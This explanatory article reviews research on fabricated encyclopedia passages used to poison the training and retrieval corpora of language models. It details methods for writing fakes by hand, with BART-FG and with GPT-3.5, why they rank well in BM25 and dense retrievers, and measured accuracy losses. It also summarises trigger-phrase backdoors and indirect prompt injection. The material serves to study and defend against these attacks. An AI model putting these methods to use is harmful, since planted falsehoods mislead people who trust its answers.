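# Fabricated encyclopedia articles as misinformation attacks on language models

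## How a false encyclopedia article reaches a model's answer

A fabricated encyclopedia article states something false as fact in the style of an encyclopedia. Its author may invent the subject or change a date, a name or a verb in a real article. Such hoaxes used to affect mainly the people who read them. They now reach more people through language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train the models on encyclopedia text and connect them to search systems that contain it. A model can then repeat a false sentence in an answer to someone who never opened the article.

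Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, define misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent, which includes both a Wikipedia editor's honest mistake and a deliberate lie. Experiments on fabricated articles mostly imitate deliberate lies. Researchers write false passages, add them to a collection of true ones, which they leave in place, and count how many answers go wrong. This procedure is usually called corpus poisoning, or, more mildly, corpus pollution.

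### Why language models lean on Wikipedia

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it predicts the next word of an enormous body of text, the training corpus. As it does so, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Wikipedia suits this purpose well because it is long, orderly, factual prose under a free licence. According to *MegaWika 2* (2025), every known pretraining recipe includes it, and some developers use it again in a final stage of training. They also often make it count for more in training than its size alone would.

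Wikipedia's text is also easy to get. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service for large users, gives away a dataset of every English and French article, 10.5 million in all, at roughly 48 gigabytes. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) calls Wikipedia one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. Enterprise has a commercial interest in saying so, but its customers, who include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, seem to agree.

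Training on an article does not guarantee that a model can recall it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with seven to eight billion weights each, small by current standards, and found that they recalled only about half of a sample of Wikipedia subjects. Larger models retain more, but no model's weights contain information about events after its training ended. Developers therefore let models look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

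Wikipedia is also the standard collection for research on this method. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) reports that a search index of the entire English edition takes up 16.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Two routes to the answer

A fabricated article can reach a model's answer through the training corpus or through the retrieval corpus, which is the set of passages a system searches when someone asks a question.

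The first route takes effect immediately and can be reversed. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed this with accurate text in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from each date's copy of Wikipedia, and asked the same system who held each post, without retraining it between runs. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The researchers presented replacing the index as a convenient way to update a system's knowledge, and it is when the text is true. But a false passage can also affect answers as soon as it is in the index, and it stops affecting them when it is removed.

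The fake article has to be removed from the corpus that the system searches, though, and that corpus may not be Wikipedia itself. The index in that study was a copy already more than a year old when the paper appeared. Wikimedia Enterprise sells a live stream of edits, a downloadable file updated hourly, and the latest version of single articles on request. A customer using the live stream could remove a fake within moments of its deletion from Wikipedia, while a laboratory using an old download will keep serving it until somebody rebuilds the index.

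The second route is slower and harder to undo. Once a model has trained on a false article, the article's influence is mixed into the model's weights with that of all the other training data, and deleting the page from Wikipedia does not remove it. The developer would have to retrain the model or train it further on corrected text. The later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot does not reliably remove the influence either. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted false comparisons in pretraining data and could still measure their effect after that stage.

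A single system can also draw on both its weights and the passages it retrieves. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of one set of questions right, using its weights and perhaps clues in the passages. So a model may have correct information in its weights and false information in its passages, or the reverse, and much of the research on fabricated articles examines which one the model's answer follows.

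### The retriever and the reader

A retrieval system has two parts. The retriever picks the passages most relevant to a question, and the reader produces an answer from them.

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) describe the steps in full in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables, lists and infoboxes, and split the remaining prose into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title attached. For every question, the retriever scores the passages and sends the best few, typically 20 to 100, to a second model called the reader, which copies out the words that seem to answer the question. In newer systems, a language model writes a reply instead. The reader receives each passage as a title and 100 words, without the edit history, the talk page or any sign of who wrote it.

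The older way to score a passage is to match words. BM25, the usual formula, adds up a contribution from each word that the question and the passage share. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and an adjustment for length keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they contain more words. The method is fast and needs no training, but it misses synonyms. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a word-matching retriever has trouble connecting to a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron".

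Learned retrieval, also called dense retrieval, deals with this by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network, E_Q, turns the question q into a list of 768 numbers, and another, E_P, does the same for each passage p. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Each training example pairs a question with one passage that answers it and several that do not, and an algorithm adjusts the networks until the right passage scores highest. The networks then place "bad guy" and "villain" near each other. On questions people typed into Google, the learned retriever's top 20 passages included an answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, a well-known test set, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that SQuAD favours BM25, since the people who wrote the questions could see the passage and reused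 its words. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) finds that combining the two methods works best in most cases.

Neither score measures whether a passage is true. BM25 counts shared words, and dense retrievers are trained to favor passages that look like answers. If someone copies a real passage and changes one name in it, nearly all the words stay the same, and the vector probably moves very little. The fake should then rank about as high as the original. It can also do harm even if the reader's answer does not repeat the false claim, because the reader sees only the top few passages and the fake may take the place of a true one. According to the same survey, a reader that works from retrieved text cannot make up for a retriever that fails to return the answer.

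### Measuring the damage

The common measure is exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to an accepted one. A correct answer with an extra word can count as a miss, so researchers often also report F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) added rewritten Wikipedia passages to a search corpus. When the corpus contained fakes aimed at the test questions, the exact-match (EM) score of a reader called DeBERTa-V3 fell from 62.30 to 29.52, a drop of 32.78 points, or about 53% of its starting score. An older reader, RoBERTa, fell from 53.72 to 25.29. It lost fewer points (28.43), but this was also about 53% of its starting score, so by that measure the better reader was no more robust than the weaker one.

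### What the attacker wants, knows and can write

A fall in exact match (EM) means that the system gave the right answer less often, but EM doesn't record what the system answered instead, which may be all an attacker cares about.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who picks a question and the wrong answer they want the system to give, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" It measures the attack success rate, the share of chosen questions that get the attacker's answer. *ShieldRAG* (2026) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the reply supports the attacker's answer rather than the correct one. If the system says it does not know or gives a different wrong answer, the attack has failed, but the system's exact-match (EM) score still suffers. A 33-point fall in EM therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack succeeded on a third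 of the questions.

It matters a great deal whether the attacker knows which questions users will ask. A targeted attacker writes fakes to change the answers to chosen questions, while an untargeted attacker falsifies articles without knowing what anyone will ask. Most recent work assumes the targeted case, though some of it calls the attack "black-box", which means only that the attacker cannot inspect the system's components. *ToxicRAG* (2026) does not call its setting "knowledge-free", because its attacker knows the target questions, despite not using the internals of the retriever or the model. Assuming that the attacker knows the questions is partly reasonable for an encyclopedia. Anyone who falsifies the article on a battle can guess that people will ask when it took place and who won, but not how they will word it.

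The attackers in these studies can usually add text but not change or delete what is already there. The one in *ToxicRAG*, for example, adds a single document per question. *InceptionRAG* (2026) allows a small number of documents and names Wikipedia edits as one way to get them in. A real Wikipedia editor can also overwrite the true sentence, but other editors can revert the change, a possibility the experiments leave out. *ToxicRAG* also leaves out of scope whether a given system would ever take in the attacker's text.

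For an added text to work, the retriever must pick it and the model must then give the false answer because of it. Zou and colleagues treat these as separate conditions. A text that merely repeats the question, for example, would rank very high but would not mislead the model. They therefore join two pieces in each text, one that matches the question and one that supports the false answer. With five such texts per question among 2.7 million clean ones, they reached a success rate of 97% on one set of questions. A fabricated article may already contain much of the first piece, since an article about a subject tends to contain the words that people use to ask about it.

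### Backdoors and hidden instructions

News of "poisoned" models is often about backdoors rather than false articles. A backdoor is bad behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, usually an odd phrase, appears in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents made of a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

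The study planted no false facts, so 250 is not an estimate of how many fake articles it takes to change one. Its other backdoors made models switch to German or comply with harmful requests. The number could plausibly differ for a false fact such as a wrong date, because the clean data includes pages that give the right date but nothing that contradicts an invented trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. Alongside three backdoors, they tested what they call belief manipulation, which needs no trigger and can affect any user who asks about the subject. Fabricated articles are a form of belief manipulation, although Zhang and colleagues planted imitation chats rather than encyclopedia entries.

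In indirect prompt injection, hidden instructions reach the model through retrieval. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes how an attacker places a command in a document and waits for the system to fetch it for a user. The command might tell the model to give a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up, whereas a fabricated article contains no instructions.

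Because of this difference, a tool that looks for commands will find none in a false article. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested a detector on passages from the *PoisonedRAG* attack, including one that gives the wrong number of episodes for a season of a television show. The detector flagged 14.3% of these passages before its developers tuned it to recognise injected instructions, and 0.7% afterwards. According to the paper, tuning made the detector better at spotting text that looks like an instruction but somewhat less sensitive to unusual text in general, and the detector never had a way to check facts.

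## Rewritten Wikipedia passages in a search corpus

The comparison between hand-written and machine-written fakes goes back to a study that Liangming Pan, Wenhu Chen, Min-Yen Kan and William Yang Wang first posted in 2021. They published a heavily reworked version in November 2023. The two versions share an idea and much of their material, but the team tested the fakes differently in each and reached different conclusions about whether people or machines wrote the more deceptive ones.

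An attacker changes some facts in a real Wikipedia passage and puts the altered copy in the retrieval corpus next to the original. Earlier work on question answering had mostly assumed that whatever a retriever fetched from Wikipedia was true. The study used the 2,036 distinct passages in the validation part of the SQuAD test set.

### Fakes written by hand

For the hand-written fakes, the team hired 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Workers had to live in one of five English-speaking countries and have an approval rating of at least 90%. For each task, a worker read one real passage and wrote a false version of it, which took five minutes on average and paid one dollar. Three graduate students in computer science checked the work and accepted about 94% of it. This produced 2,023 fakes, one for nearly every passage. At a dollar and five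 minutes each, they cost about $2,000 in wages and took about 170 hours to write.

The instructions required workers to make at least one more edit than the passage had sentences (five edits for four sentences, for example), and one edit had to rewrite at least half a sentence. The edits had to contradict the original. Workers could test this by thinking of a question about the changed fact and checking whether its answer differed between the two versions. Rewording "to earn their third Super Bowl title" as "to win the Super Bowl" fails that test, because both versions can be true. Changing "Super Bowl L" to "Super Bowl H" was too trivial to count. The result also had to read fluently and contain no obvious blunder, such as a stadium in "New York City, California".

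The worked example in the instructions is a passage on Super Bowl 50, the American football final that the Denver Broncos won in February 2016 at Levi's Stadium in California. In the fake version, the San Francisco 49ers win it in New Orleans. The fake also describes Super Bowl 50 as the 48th Super Bowl and the first played in the United States, and the 49ers as champions of a conference they do not play in. A football fan would spot these errors at once, but a system answering "Who won Super Bowl 50?" needs only the sentence that names the winner, and that sentence is fluent.

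Workers were also instructed to change the details that readers would usually ask about, such as a time, place, purpose or outcome. The workers never saw the test questions, so Pan and colleagues count this as an attack made without knowledge of them. But SQuAD's question writers had also looked at a passage and picked out something worth asking about, so the workers were in effect guessing the questions and were probably good at it.

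### Fakes written by a model

The machine-written fakes came from BART-FG (BART Fake Passage Generator), which the team built from BART, an openly available language model with 406 million weights. They wanted to change a passage's key information and leave the rest as it was. Having a model such as GPT-2 write passages freely gives an attacker little control over which facts change.

BART-FG edits each sentence by removing a name or phrase and filling the gap with a different one. It repeats this for a set number of rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, so later edits can fit earlier ones. For example, if the first round changes "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", the next can change "California" to "Georgia" so that the city and state match again.

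The cutting step has two versions. One uses software that recognises named entities, such as people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. The other uses a parser to divide the sentence into grammatical units and picks from those. Both remove a complete unit such as "Super Bowl 50" rather than a fragment such as "Bowl 50", which would be hard to replace sensibly.

To teach BART to fill the gaps, the team trained it further on the whole of Wikipedia. They took a sentence S_t made of the words w_1 to w_n, removed the words from w_a to w_b, and surrounded what was left with context from the same article:

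S_1, S_(t−1), w_1 … w_(a−1), gap, w_(b+1) … w_n, S_(t+1) → w_a … w_b

The input on the left consists of the article's first sentence, the damaged sentence, and the sentences immediately before and after it. The output on the right is the missing words. The first sentence gives the model the article's subject, and the neighbouring sentences provide context for the gap.

In training, BART learned to restore the original Wikipedia text. BART-FG then introduces falsehoods by requiring a phrase that differs from the one it cut out. Because the model has learned what kind of phrase normally fits, it tends to replace a date with another date and a stadium with another stadium. Its input includes little of the passage beyond the neighbouring sentences, however, so a fake could easily contradict text further down.

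A program like this can also make as many fakes as its owner wants. The team generated ten per passage, with the model choosing words partly at random so that they would differ, and then removed the duplicates.

### Six ways to falsify a passage

Pan and colleagues sorted the alterations into six common types.

| Type | Real passage | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a name, date or number | The game took place on February 7, 2016 in Santa Clara | It took place on December 7, 2015 in Denver |
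| Replacing a verb with its opposite | Boycotts of goods made by child labour may "force" children into more dangerous work | They may "prevent" children from turning to it |
| Adding a restriction | Tesla worked "every day" | Tesla worked "every day but Sunday" |
| Rewriting a whole sentence | A study finds that boycotts can hurt the children they are meant to help | The study finds no major harm and calls boycotting the best solution |
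| Swapping two things | Analysis of algorithms is "the former", complexity theory "the latter" | The two words change places |
| Making several linked replacements | Eisenhower's support for the space programme was modest until Sputnik | Eisenhower's support for MK Ultra ended with the Cuban missile crisis |

Both the workers and BART-FG often replaced names, dates and numbers. The workers also commonly rewrote whole sentences, which BART-FG rarely did, as one would expect from a program that fills one gap at a time. The workers were better at making several changes that fit together into a coherent false story. The fake in the last example changes the subject of the whole sentence from the space race to another part of the Cold War, MK Ultra, which was a secret CIA programme of experiments on mind control.

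Some of these changes are tiny, such as swapping "former" and "latter", which reverses a passage's meaning but leaves nearly every word in place. A retriever that counts shared words cannot tell such a fake from the original, and a reader has to work out what each word refers to in order to notice the swap.

### Five polluted corpora

For the main test in the 2023 version, the team drew one million paragraphs from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 August 2019, including every SQuAD passage. BM25, the word-matching formula, retrieved five passages for each question, and a reader model extracted an answer from them. The team then added fake passages in five ways and reran the test each time.

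The Human setting adds the workers' fake passages to the corpus. Names adds passages in which BART-FG replaced every named entity, and Phrases adds passages in which it replaced three grammatical units per sentence. Hybrid combines all three. In the Targeted setting, the attacker knows the test questions and uses BART-FG to replace exactly the words that answer them. The scores below are for DeBERTa-V3, the strongest of the five readers.

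| Corpus | Fakes added | Fakes per 100 real passages | Exact match (EM) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 62.30 | |
| Human | 2,023 | 0.2 | 58.16 | 4.14 |
| Phrases | 19,796 | 2.0 | 50.88 | 11.42 |
| Names | 18,233 | 1.8 | 48.74 | 13.56 |
| Hybrid | 40,052 | 4.0 | 48.14 | 14.16 |
| Targeted | 10,101 | 1.0 | 29.52 | 32.78 |

Most of the shortfall in the clean score of 62.30 probably comes from the search. In the 2021 version, a reader called RoBERTa-large scored 87.25 when the researchers gave it the right passage, but 53.72 when BM25 had to find that passage among a million. The system was therefore already missing many answers before the attack.

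Pan and colleagues stress that even slight contamination does damage. Fakes made up a small percentage of each corpus, but they were common among the passages on the subject of any one question. Only those passages matter, since a passage about Melbourne's climate does not compete with one about Tesla's working hours. The Human corpus had one fake for each real passage under attack, and the Names corpus had about nine. If the team had used all of Wikipedia instead of a million paragraphs, the overall share of fakes would have shrunk to almost nothing, but the balance of real and fake passages about Melbourne would have changed much less.

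Knowing the questions helped the attacker far more than adding more fakes did. The Targeted corpus contained little more than half as many fakes as the Names corpus but lowered DeBERTa-V3's score by more than twice as many points. An untargeted fake often leaves the answer to a question unchanged. For example, a passage that moves Super Bowl 50 to New Orleans but keeps the Broncos as winners still gives the right answer to a question about who won. The Targeted setting is close to a worst case, though, because the attacker knows both the questions and which words in the passage the test accepts as the answer.

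Adding more untargeted fakes soon had little further effect. The Hybrid corpus had over twice as many as the Names corpus, yet DeBERTa-V3 lost only another 0.60 points, and SpanBERT, another reader, scored very slightly higher (44.18 against 44.01). With only five places to fill, there is no room for a twentieth fake about the same passage. Pan and colleagues' conclusion that misinformation is especially effective at scale holds for the step from one fake per passage to nine or ten, but their figures show hardly any further gain beyond it.

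Phrases did less harm than Names even though it had more fakes. Part of the reason may be that BART-FG replaced every name in the Names setting but only three units per sentence in the Phrases setting. SQuAD's questions also often ask for a name, a date or a number, so a program that replaces all of these will replace many answers even without access to the questions.

Scores fell by similar amounts for all five readers, by 3.98 to 5.25 points with the Human corpus and by 28.43 to 32.78 points with the Targeted corpus.

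The losses look smaller in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The Human corpus lowered DeBERTa-V3's F1 by 3.03 points and its exact match (EM) score by 4.14. EM is the better measure for this kind of attack because F1 can give credit for false answers. If the right answer is "February 7, 2016", a reader model that answers "February 7, 2015" still gets credit for the day and month.

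### How the fakes got past the retriever

The reader receives only five passages per question, and the fakes are the only new passages in the corpus, so an answer can change only if a fake reaches the top five. (Adding passages also shifts BM25's word statistics slightly, but hardly enough to matter.) The drop in accuracy therefore gives a minimum for how often the fakes were retrieved. In the targeted attack, DeBERTa-V3 lost about 33 correct answers per hundred questions. At least one fake must have reached its top five for roughly a third of all questions, and for more than half of those it had previously answered correctly. The true rate was surely higher, since a reader sometimes answers correctly even when its passages include a fake.

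Pan and colleagues found that a better retriever did not solve the problem. The rewritten passages lowered the system's performance more with ColBERT-V2, a learned retriever that was among the best available, than with BM25.

ColBERT-V2 belongs to the family of dense retrievers, but it does not squeeze a whole passage into one list of numbers. It keeps a list for each word of the question (q_i) and each word of the passage (p_j). For every word of the question it finds the closest word in the passage, and it adds up these best matches:

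score(q, p) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

If someone replaces the Denver Broncos with the San Francisco 49ers in a passage about who won Super Bowl 50, the fake should score about as well as the original for the question "Which NFL team won Super Bowl 50?" Only the answer has changed, and the question does not contain the answer, so every word of the question still finds nearly the same match. The same is true of almost any targeted fake, which makes altering the answer a particularly safe edit for an attacker. Changing "Super Bowl 50" to "Super Bowl 48", by contrast, would make the fake harder to find for anyone asking about Super Bowl 50.

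BM25 misses many relevant passages, both true and false, which gives the system some accidental protection. ColBERT-V2 is better at finding passages on the subject of a question, including the fakes. A system with a better retriever also tends to answer more questions correctly before an attack, so it has more correct answers to lose. This does not justify keeping a bad retriever, which would lose correct answers every day in order to lose fewer during an attack. But developers cannot expect better retrieval alone to solve the problem.

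### Who deceives better, people or machines?

In the corpus test, machine-written fakes lowered DeBERTa-V3's score by 11 to 14 points, while the workers' fakes lowered it by 4. But there were nine or ten times as many machine-written fakes, so the test cannot separate the effect of the writer's skill from that of the number of copies. Ten near-copies of a passage can fill all five places in the search results and exclude the true passage, whereas a single hand-written fake can fill only one.

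Dividing the loss by the number of fakes does not settle whether people or the program wrote more effective ones. Each additional fake about a passage does less harm than the last, so this calculation favours whichever side wrote fewer. The workers' fakes caused a loss of about 2.0 points per thousand and the Names fakes about 0.7, which would make people nearly three times as effective. The corpus test does establish that a small program can do more damage than 104 paid workers by producing more text, which may be all that matters to a real attacker.

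The 2021 version contains a fairer comparison that involved no search. Pan and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large the true passage with a fixed number of fakes from a single source, and compared the scores. They also measured how much of the text each source had changed, by counting the edits needed to turn the real passage into the fake and dividing by the length of the passage. BART-FG ran for one, two or three rounds.

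| What accompanied the true passage | Text changed | EM with one | EM with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated real passages | | 84.97 | 80.01 |
| Fakes by GPT-2 | 54% | 83.03 | 79.73 |
| Fakes by BART-FG, one round | 25% | 81.40 | 74.27 |
| Fakes by BART-FG, two rounds | 38% | 78.85 | 68.86 |
| Fakes by BART-FG, three rounds | 46% | 77.51 | 66.64 |
| Fakes by the workers | 19% | 72.02 | |

RoBERTa-large scored 87.25 when given only the true passage. Adding one hand-written fake lowered the score by 15 points, while adding one fake from the best version of BART-FG lowered it by 10, even though the human writers had changed less than half as much of the text. Adding two of the BART-FG fakes lowered the score to 72.20, about the same as with one hand-written fake.

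GPT-2 produced very poor results. The team gave it the first fifth of each passage and had it write the rest. Its text tended to stray from the subject, and four of its passages did barely more harm than four real passages about something else. A fabricated passage has to contradict the true one on the point in question, which fluent text on a loosely related subject does not do.

The rows for unrelated passages also rule out a duller explanation, that readers simply get confused when they have more to read. Across the four readers in the 2021 version, unrelated passages cost about 9% of the clean score and a mixture of hand-written and machine-written fakes about 29%. (The 2021 version puts the second figure at 41%, because it divides the loss by the lower score after the attack instead of by the clean one.)

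Pan and colleagues then compared the sources directly by showing the reader the true passage and one fake from every source at once. Whenever the reader answered wrongly, they checked which fake the answer came from. In 2021 they used five fakes, one written by a worker and four by machines. The worker's fake accounted for 31.8% of the errors, compared with the 20% expected if all five had been equally deceptive.

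The 2023 version repeats the test with three fakes, one by a worker and one from each of the two versions of BART-FG. This removes the difference in volume that confounds the corpus test. If all three sources were equally effective, each would cause one third of the errors, so a combined share of two thirds for the two machine sources would not show that machines are better than people. Pan and colleagues found no obvious advantage for people on this test.

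The verdict most likely changed because the machine's fakes had become more thorough. In the new version, BART-FG replaced every name in a passage, or three phrases in every sentence, and the 2021 results had already shown that more edits deceive the reader more often. Both results compare hurried workers paid a dollar a passage with one small model from before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about people and machines in general.

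The extra edits also make the fakes easier to detect. The 2021 version includes a detector that the team trained to tell real passages from fake ones. It classified 90.10% of passages correctly when the fakes came from three-round BART-FG, 78.04% for one-round BART-FG and 72.86% for the workers' fakes. With the detector, RoBERTa-large recovered to between 85 and 86 against each version of BART-FG, almost its clean score. It reached only 78.92 against the workers' fakes, which were both more deceptive and harder to detect in the 2021 tests.

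Pan and colleagues attributed the workers' success to subtlety. They thought text generators lacked the reading comprehension needed for an edit like "every day but Sunday". That is plausible, but the workers were also instructed to edit the facts that people ask about, while BART-FG in 2021 chose its phrases at random. The targeted attack suggests that the choice of target matters a great deal, because it used the same unsubtle gap-filling program on the answers and did more damage than anything else in the study.

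### People in the reader's place

The team also tested how well people answer the questions when some of the passages are fake. The answers scored 86.57 on exact match (EM) with clean passages and 69.13 with misinformation mixed in, a drop of about a fifth.

This is close to the 15 points that RoBERTa-large lost to a single hand-written fake in 2021, although the tests differ and the similarity may be partly luck. Even so, it is hard to attribute the reader models' failure to a lack of ability. If two well-written passages give different years, 2015 and 2016, the wording doesn't show which is right. A person could decide by remembering the event, checking a third source or looking at who made the edit. A reader model that has only five anonymous passages can do none of this, except where its training has taught it something about the subject.

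### How far the results reach

One of two limits that Pan and colleagues acknowledge is that SQuAD's questions are shallow. Most ask for a single fact stated in one sentence, so changing one word can be enough to make the answer wrong. If a question required several facts from different articles, an attacker would have more passages to alter, but a false fact might also contradict the others and be easier to detect. The study does not show which effect would be stronger.

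The other limit is that every fake is an altered copy of a real article. The true version was always in the corpus too, so the reader had some chance of seeing and choosing it. If someone invents a person or an event, no true article exists to contradict the false one, and the losses could well be larger than anything in the table. The 2021 version makes a similar distinction to justify the public release of BART-FG, arguing that the program makes conflicting versions of existing text and is not built to produce hoaxes or propaganda.

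Testing on SQuAD probably helped the attackers a little too, because its questions share wording with the real passage, and an altered copy keeps most of that wording. Search questions from people who hadn't seen the article would match the fake less closely, but they would also match the real passage less closely.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that up to 25% of unambiguous questions return conflicting passages in a Google search. These conflicts arise without any attacker and are presumably messier than those between a real passage and its altered copy.

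The biggest reservation is the age of the five readers, which date from 2019 to 2021. They are small programs that copy words from a passage, and unlike a current chatbot, they cannot reply that the sources disagree. They also have far less stored knowledge than a current model to weigh against a false passage. Fakes have improved as well. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used large language models to write them and measured losses of up to 87%.

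## Fake passages written by large language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

By 2023 an attacker could have a general-purpose language model write a false passage on request, instead of paying workers or training a gap-filling program. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to write such passages and measured the damage they can do.

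### Four ways to produce a false passage

For each test question, GPT-3.5 made up a short, plausible wrong answer. One question was about the minimum COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that would satisfy the US health official Anthony Fauci in June 2020. The accepted answer is 70 to 75 percent, and GPT-3.5 made up 50 percent. The team then had GPT-3.5 write text in four ways.

| Method | What GPT-3.5 received | What it wrote about Fauci |
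|---|---|---|
| Unintended error | The question only | An article that gives 50% as the minimum and calls 70–75% ideal |
| Supporting article | The question and the false answer | A new article in which Fauci, after looking at trial data, hopes for at least 50% |
| Minimal revision | The question, the false answer and a real article | A real report on a Johnson & Johnson trial, with 98% changed to 50% and Fauci's hopes adjusted to match |
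| Repetition | The question and the false answer | The same false statement in ten different wordings |

Unintended errors represent the case of an honest user who asks a model for an article and gets one with a mistake in it. Supporting articles imitate propaganda, where the writer starts from the conclusion. Minimal revision is close to what the hired workers did in Liangming Pan's earlier study, except that GPT-3.5 was given the question and the workers had to guess it. Repetition hardly produces an article, but Yikang Pan and colleagues included it to represent an attacker who wants to fool a machine and does not care how the text looks to people.

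### A few thousand fakes among 21 million passages

The main test used 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set built on Wikipedia, and a retrieval corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A second test used 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020 and a corpus of 3.3 million news passages. The team added one fake document per question, or 1,700 to 4,500 passages depending on the method and the corpus. These passages made up at most about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus and 0.1% of the news corpus.

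Four systems answered the questions. Each combined one of two retrievers, BM25 or the learned retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, with one of two readers. The readers were Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which processed 100 passages at once, and GPT-3.5 itself, which was given ten. The table gives the exact-match (EM) scores on the Wikipedia questions.

| Fakes added | Learned retriever, FiD | BM25, FiD | Learned retriever, GPT-3.5 | BM25, GPT-3.5 |
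|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.73 | 41.20 | 37.13 | 28.20 |
| Unintended errors | 47.40 | 39.27 | 35.07 | 28.33 |
| Supporting articles | 42.27 | 32.87 | 30.07 | 22.60 |
| Minimal revisions | 42.80 | 32.40 | 27.33 | 19.20 |
| Repetitions | 30.53 | 14.60 | 23.67 | 3.53 |

Deliberate fakes reduced the systems' scores by 14% to 87% relative to their starting values. The smallest relative drop came from minimal revisions against the learned retriever with FiD, and the largest from repetitions against BM25 with GPT-3.5. The 87% drop is partly due to a low starting score, since that system answered just over a quarter of the questions correctly before the attack. BM25 with FiD lost more points (26.60, compared with 24.67).

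These fakes are all targeted, with one document written for each question, so the fair comparison is with the targeted setting in the 2023 study of rewritten passages, not the workers' fakes. The scores are all exact match (EM), so they do not measure how often the systems gave the wrong answers that GPT-3.5 had made up.

The better retriever lost more in the earlier study, but here the learned retriever lost a smaller share of its score than BM25 did, with either reader and every kind of deliberate fake. Whether a better retriever helps or hurts seems to depend on what the fakes look like. Ten rewordings of one answer are well suited to fooling BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question.

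### Why crude repetition beat realistic prose

Retrieval is part of the explanation. BM25 put at least one repetitive passage in its top ten for 96.8% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 72.5% for minimal revisions and only 29.4% for supporting articles. Restating an answer ten times also restates most of the question ten times, whereas many of the words in an article are about other things.

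But retrieval cannot fully explain the damage done by repetition. The learned retriever picked repetitive passages for 48.9% of questions and revised ones for 67.1%, yet the repetitive passages did more damage (a loss of 36% against 26% with GPT-3.5 as the reader). They must therefore also have misled the reader more effectively. Yikang Pan and colleagues suggest that readers learn in training to extract an answer from text that looks relevant, and that repetition overwhelms them with apparent evidence. Volume may account for a small part of the advantage, because the repetitions filled about two passages per question and the supporting articles little more than one.

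A human editor would immediately delete ten rewordings of the same sentence, but the supporting articles are harder to spot. Three college students looked at 50 of them and 50 real Wikipedia passages, and correctly judged which were machine-written 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They improved with practice, so someone seeing such a text for the first time may do worse. For an encyclopedia that people monitor, the losses from supporting articles and revisions, roughly 14% to 32%, are probably a better guide than the 87%.

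### Topics with little true evidence

Supporting articles reduced the news systems' scores on COVID-19 questions by 33% to 59% of their starting values, compared with 15% to 20% for the systems answering Wikipedia questions. Even unintended errors reduced the news systems' scores by 15% to 39%, but the Wikipedia systems' scores by at most 6%.

Yikang Pan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of true text. When they retrieved 100 passages per question with the learned retriever, the right answer appeared in them for 82.7% of the Wikipedia questions but only 57.8% of the COVID-19 news questions. The first passage containing it ranked 8th on average for Wikipedia and 18th for the news. A reader given ten passages will therefore often have no true answer to a news question to weigh against a fake one.

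The retrieval figures partly support this. The learned retriever put supporting articles in its top ten for only 19% of the COVID-19 questions, against 50% of the Wikipedia ones, but the articles did proportionally more damage on the COVID-19 questions. The BM25 figures support it less clearly. BM25 picked supporting articles for 76% of the COVID-19 questions and 29% of the Wikipedia ones, which would by itself account for much of the difference.

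GPT-3.5's heavy training on Wikipedia probably also contributed to the unintended errors, because it made the model more likely to get the facts right when writing freely about an encyclopedia question.

Minimal revisions are an exception, since they harmed the Wikipedia and news systems about equally. A revision starts from a real article, and in a sparse corpus the closest one may have little to do with the question. For instance, the report on the Johnson & Johnson trial is an unlikely source for a question about Fauci's hopes.

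Questions about an obscure village or a minor politician on Wikipedia are likely to resemble the news case more than the average encyclopedia question does, and questions about an invented person are likely to resemble it even more.

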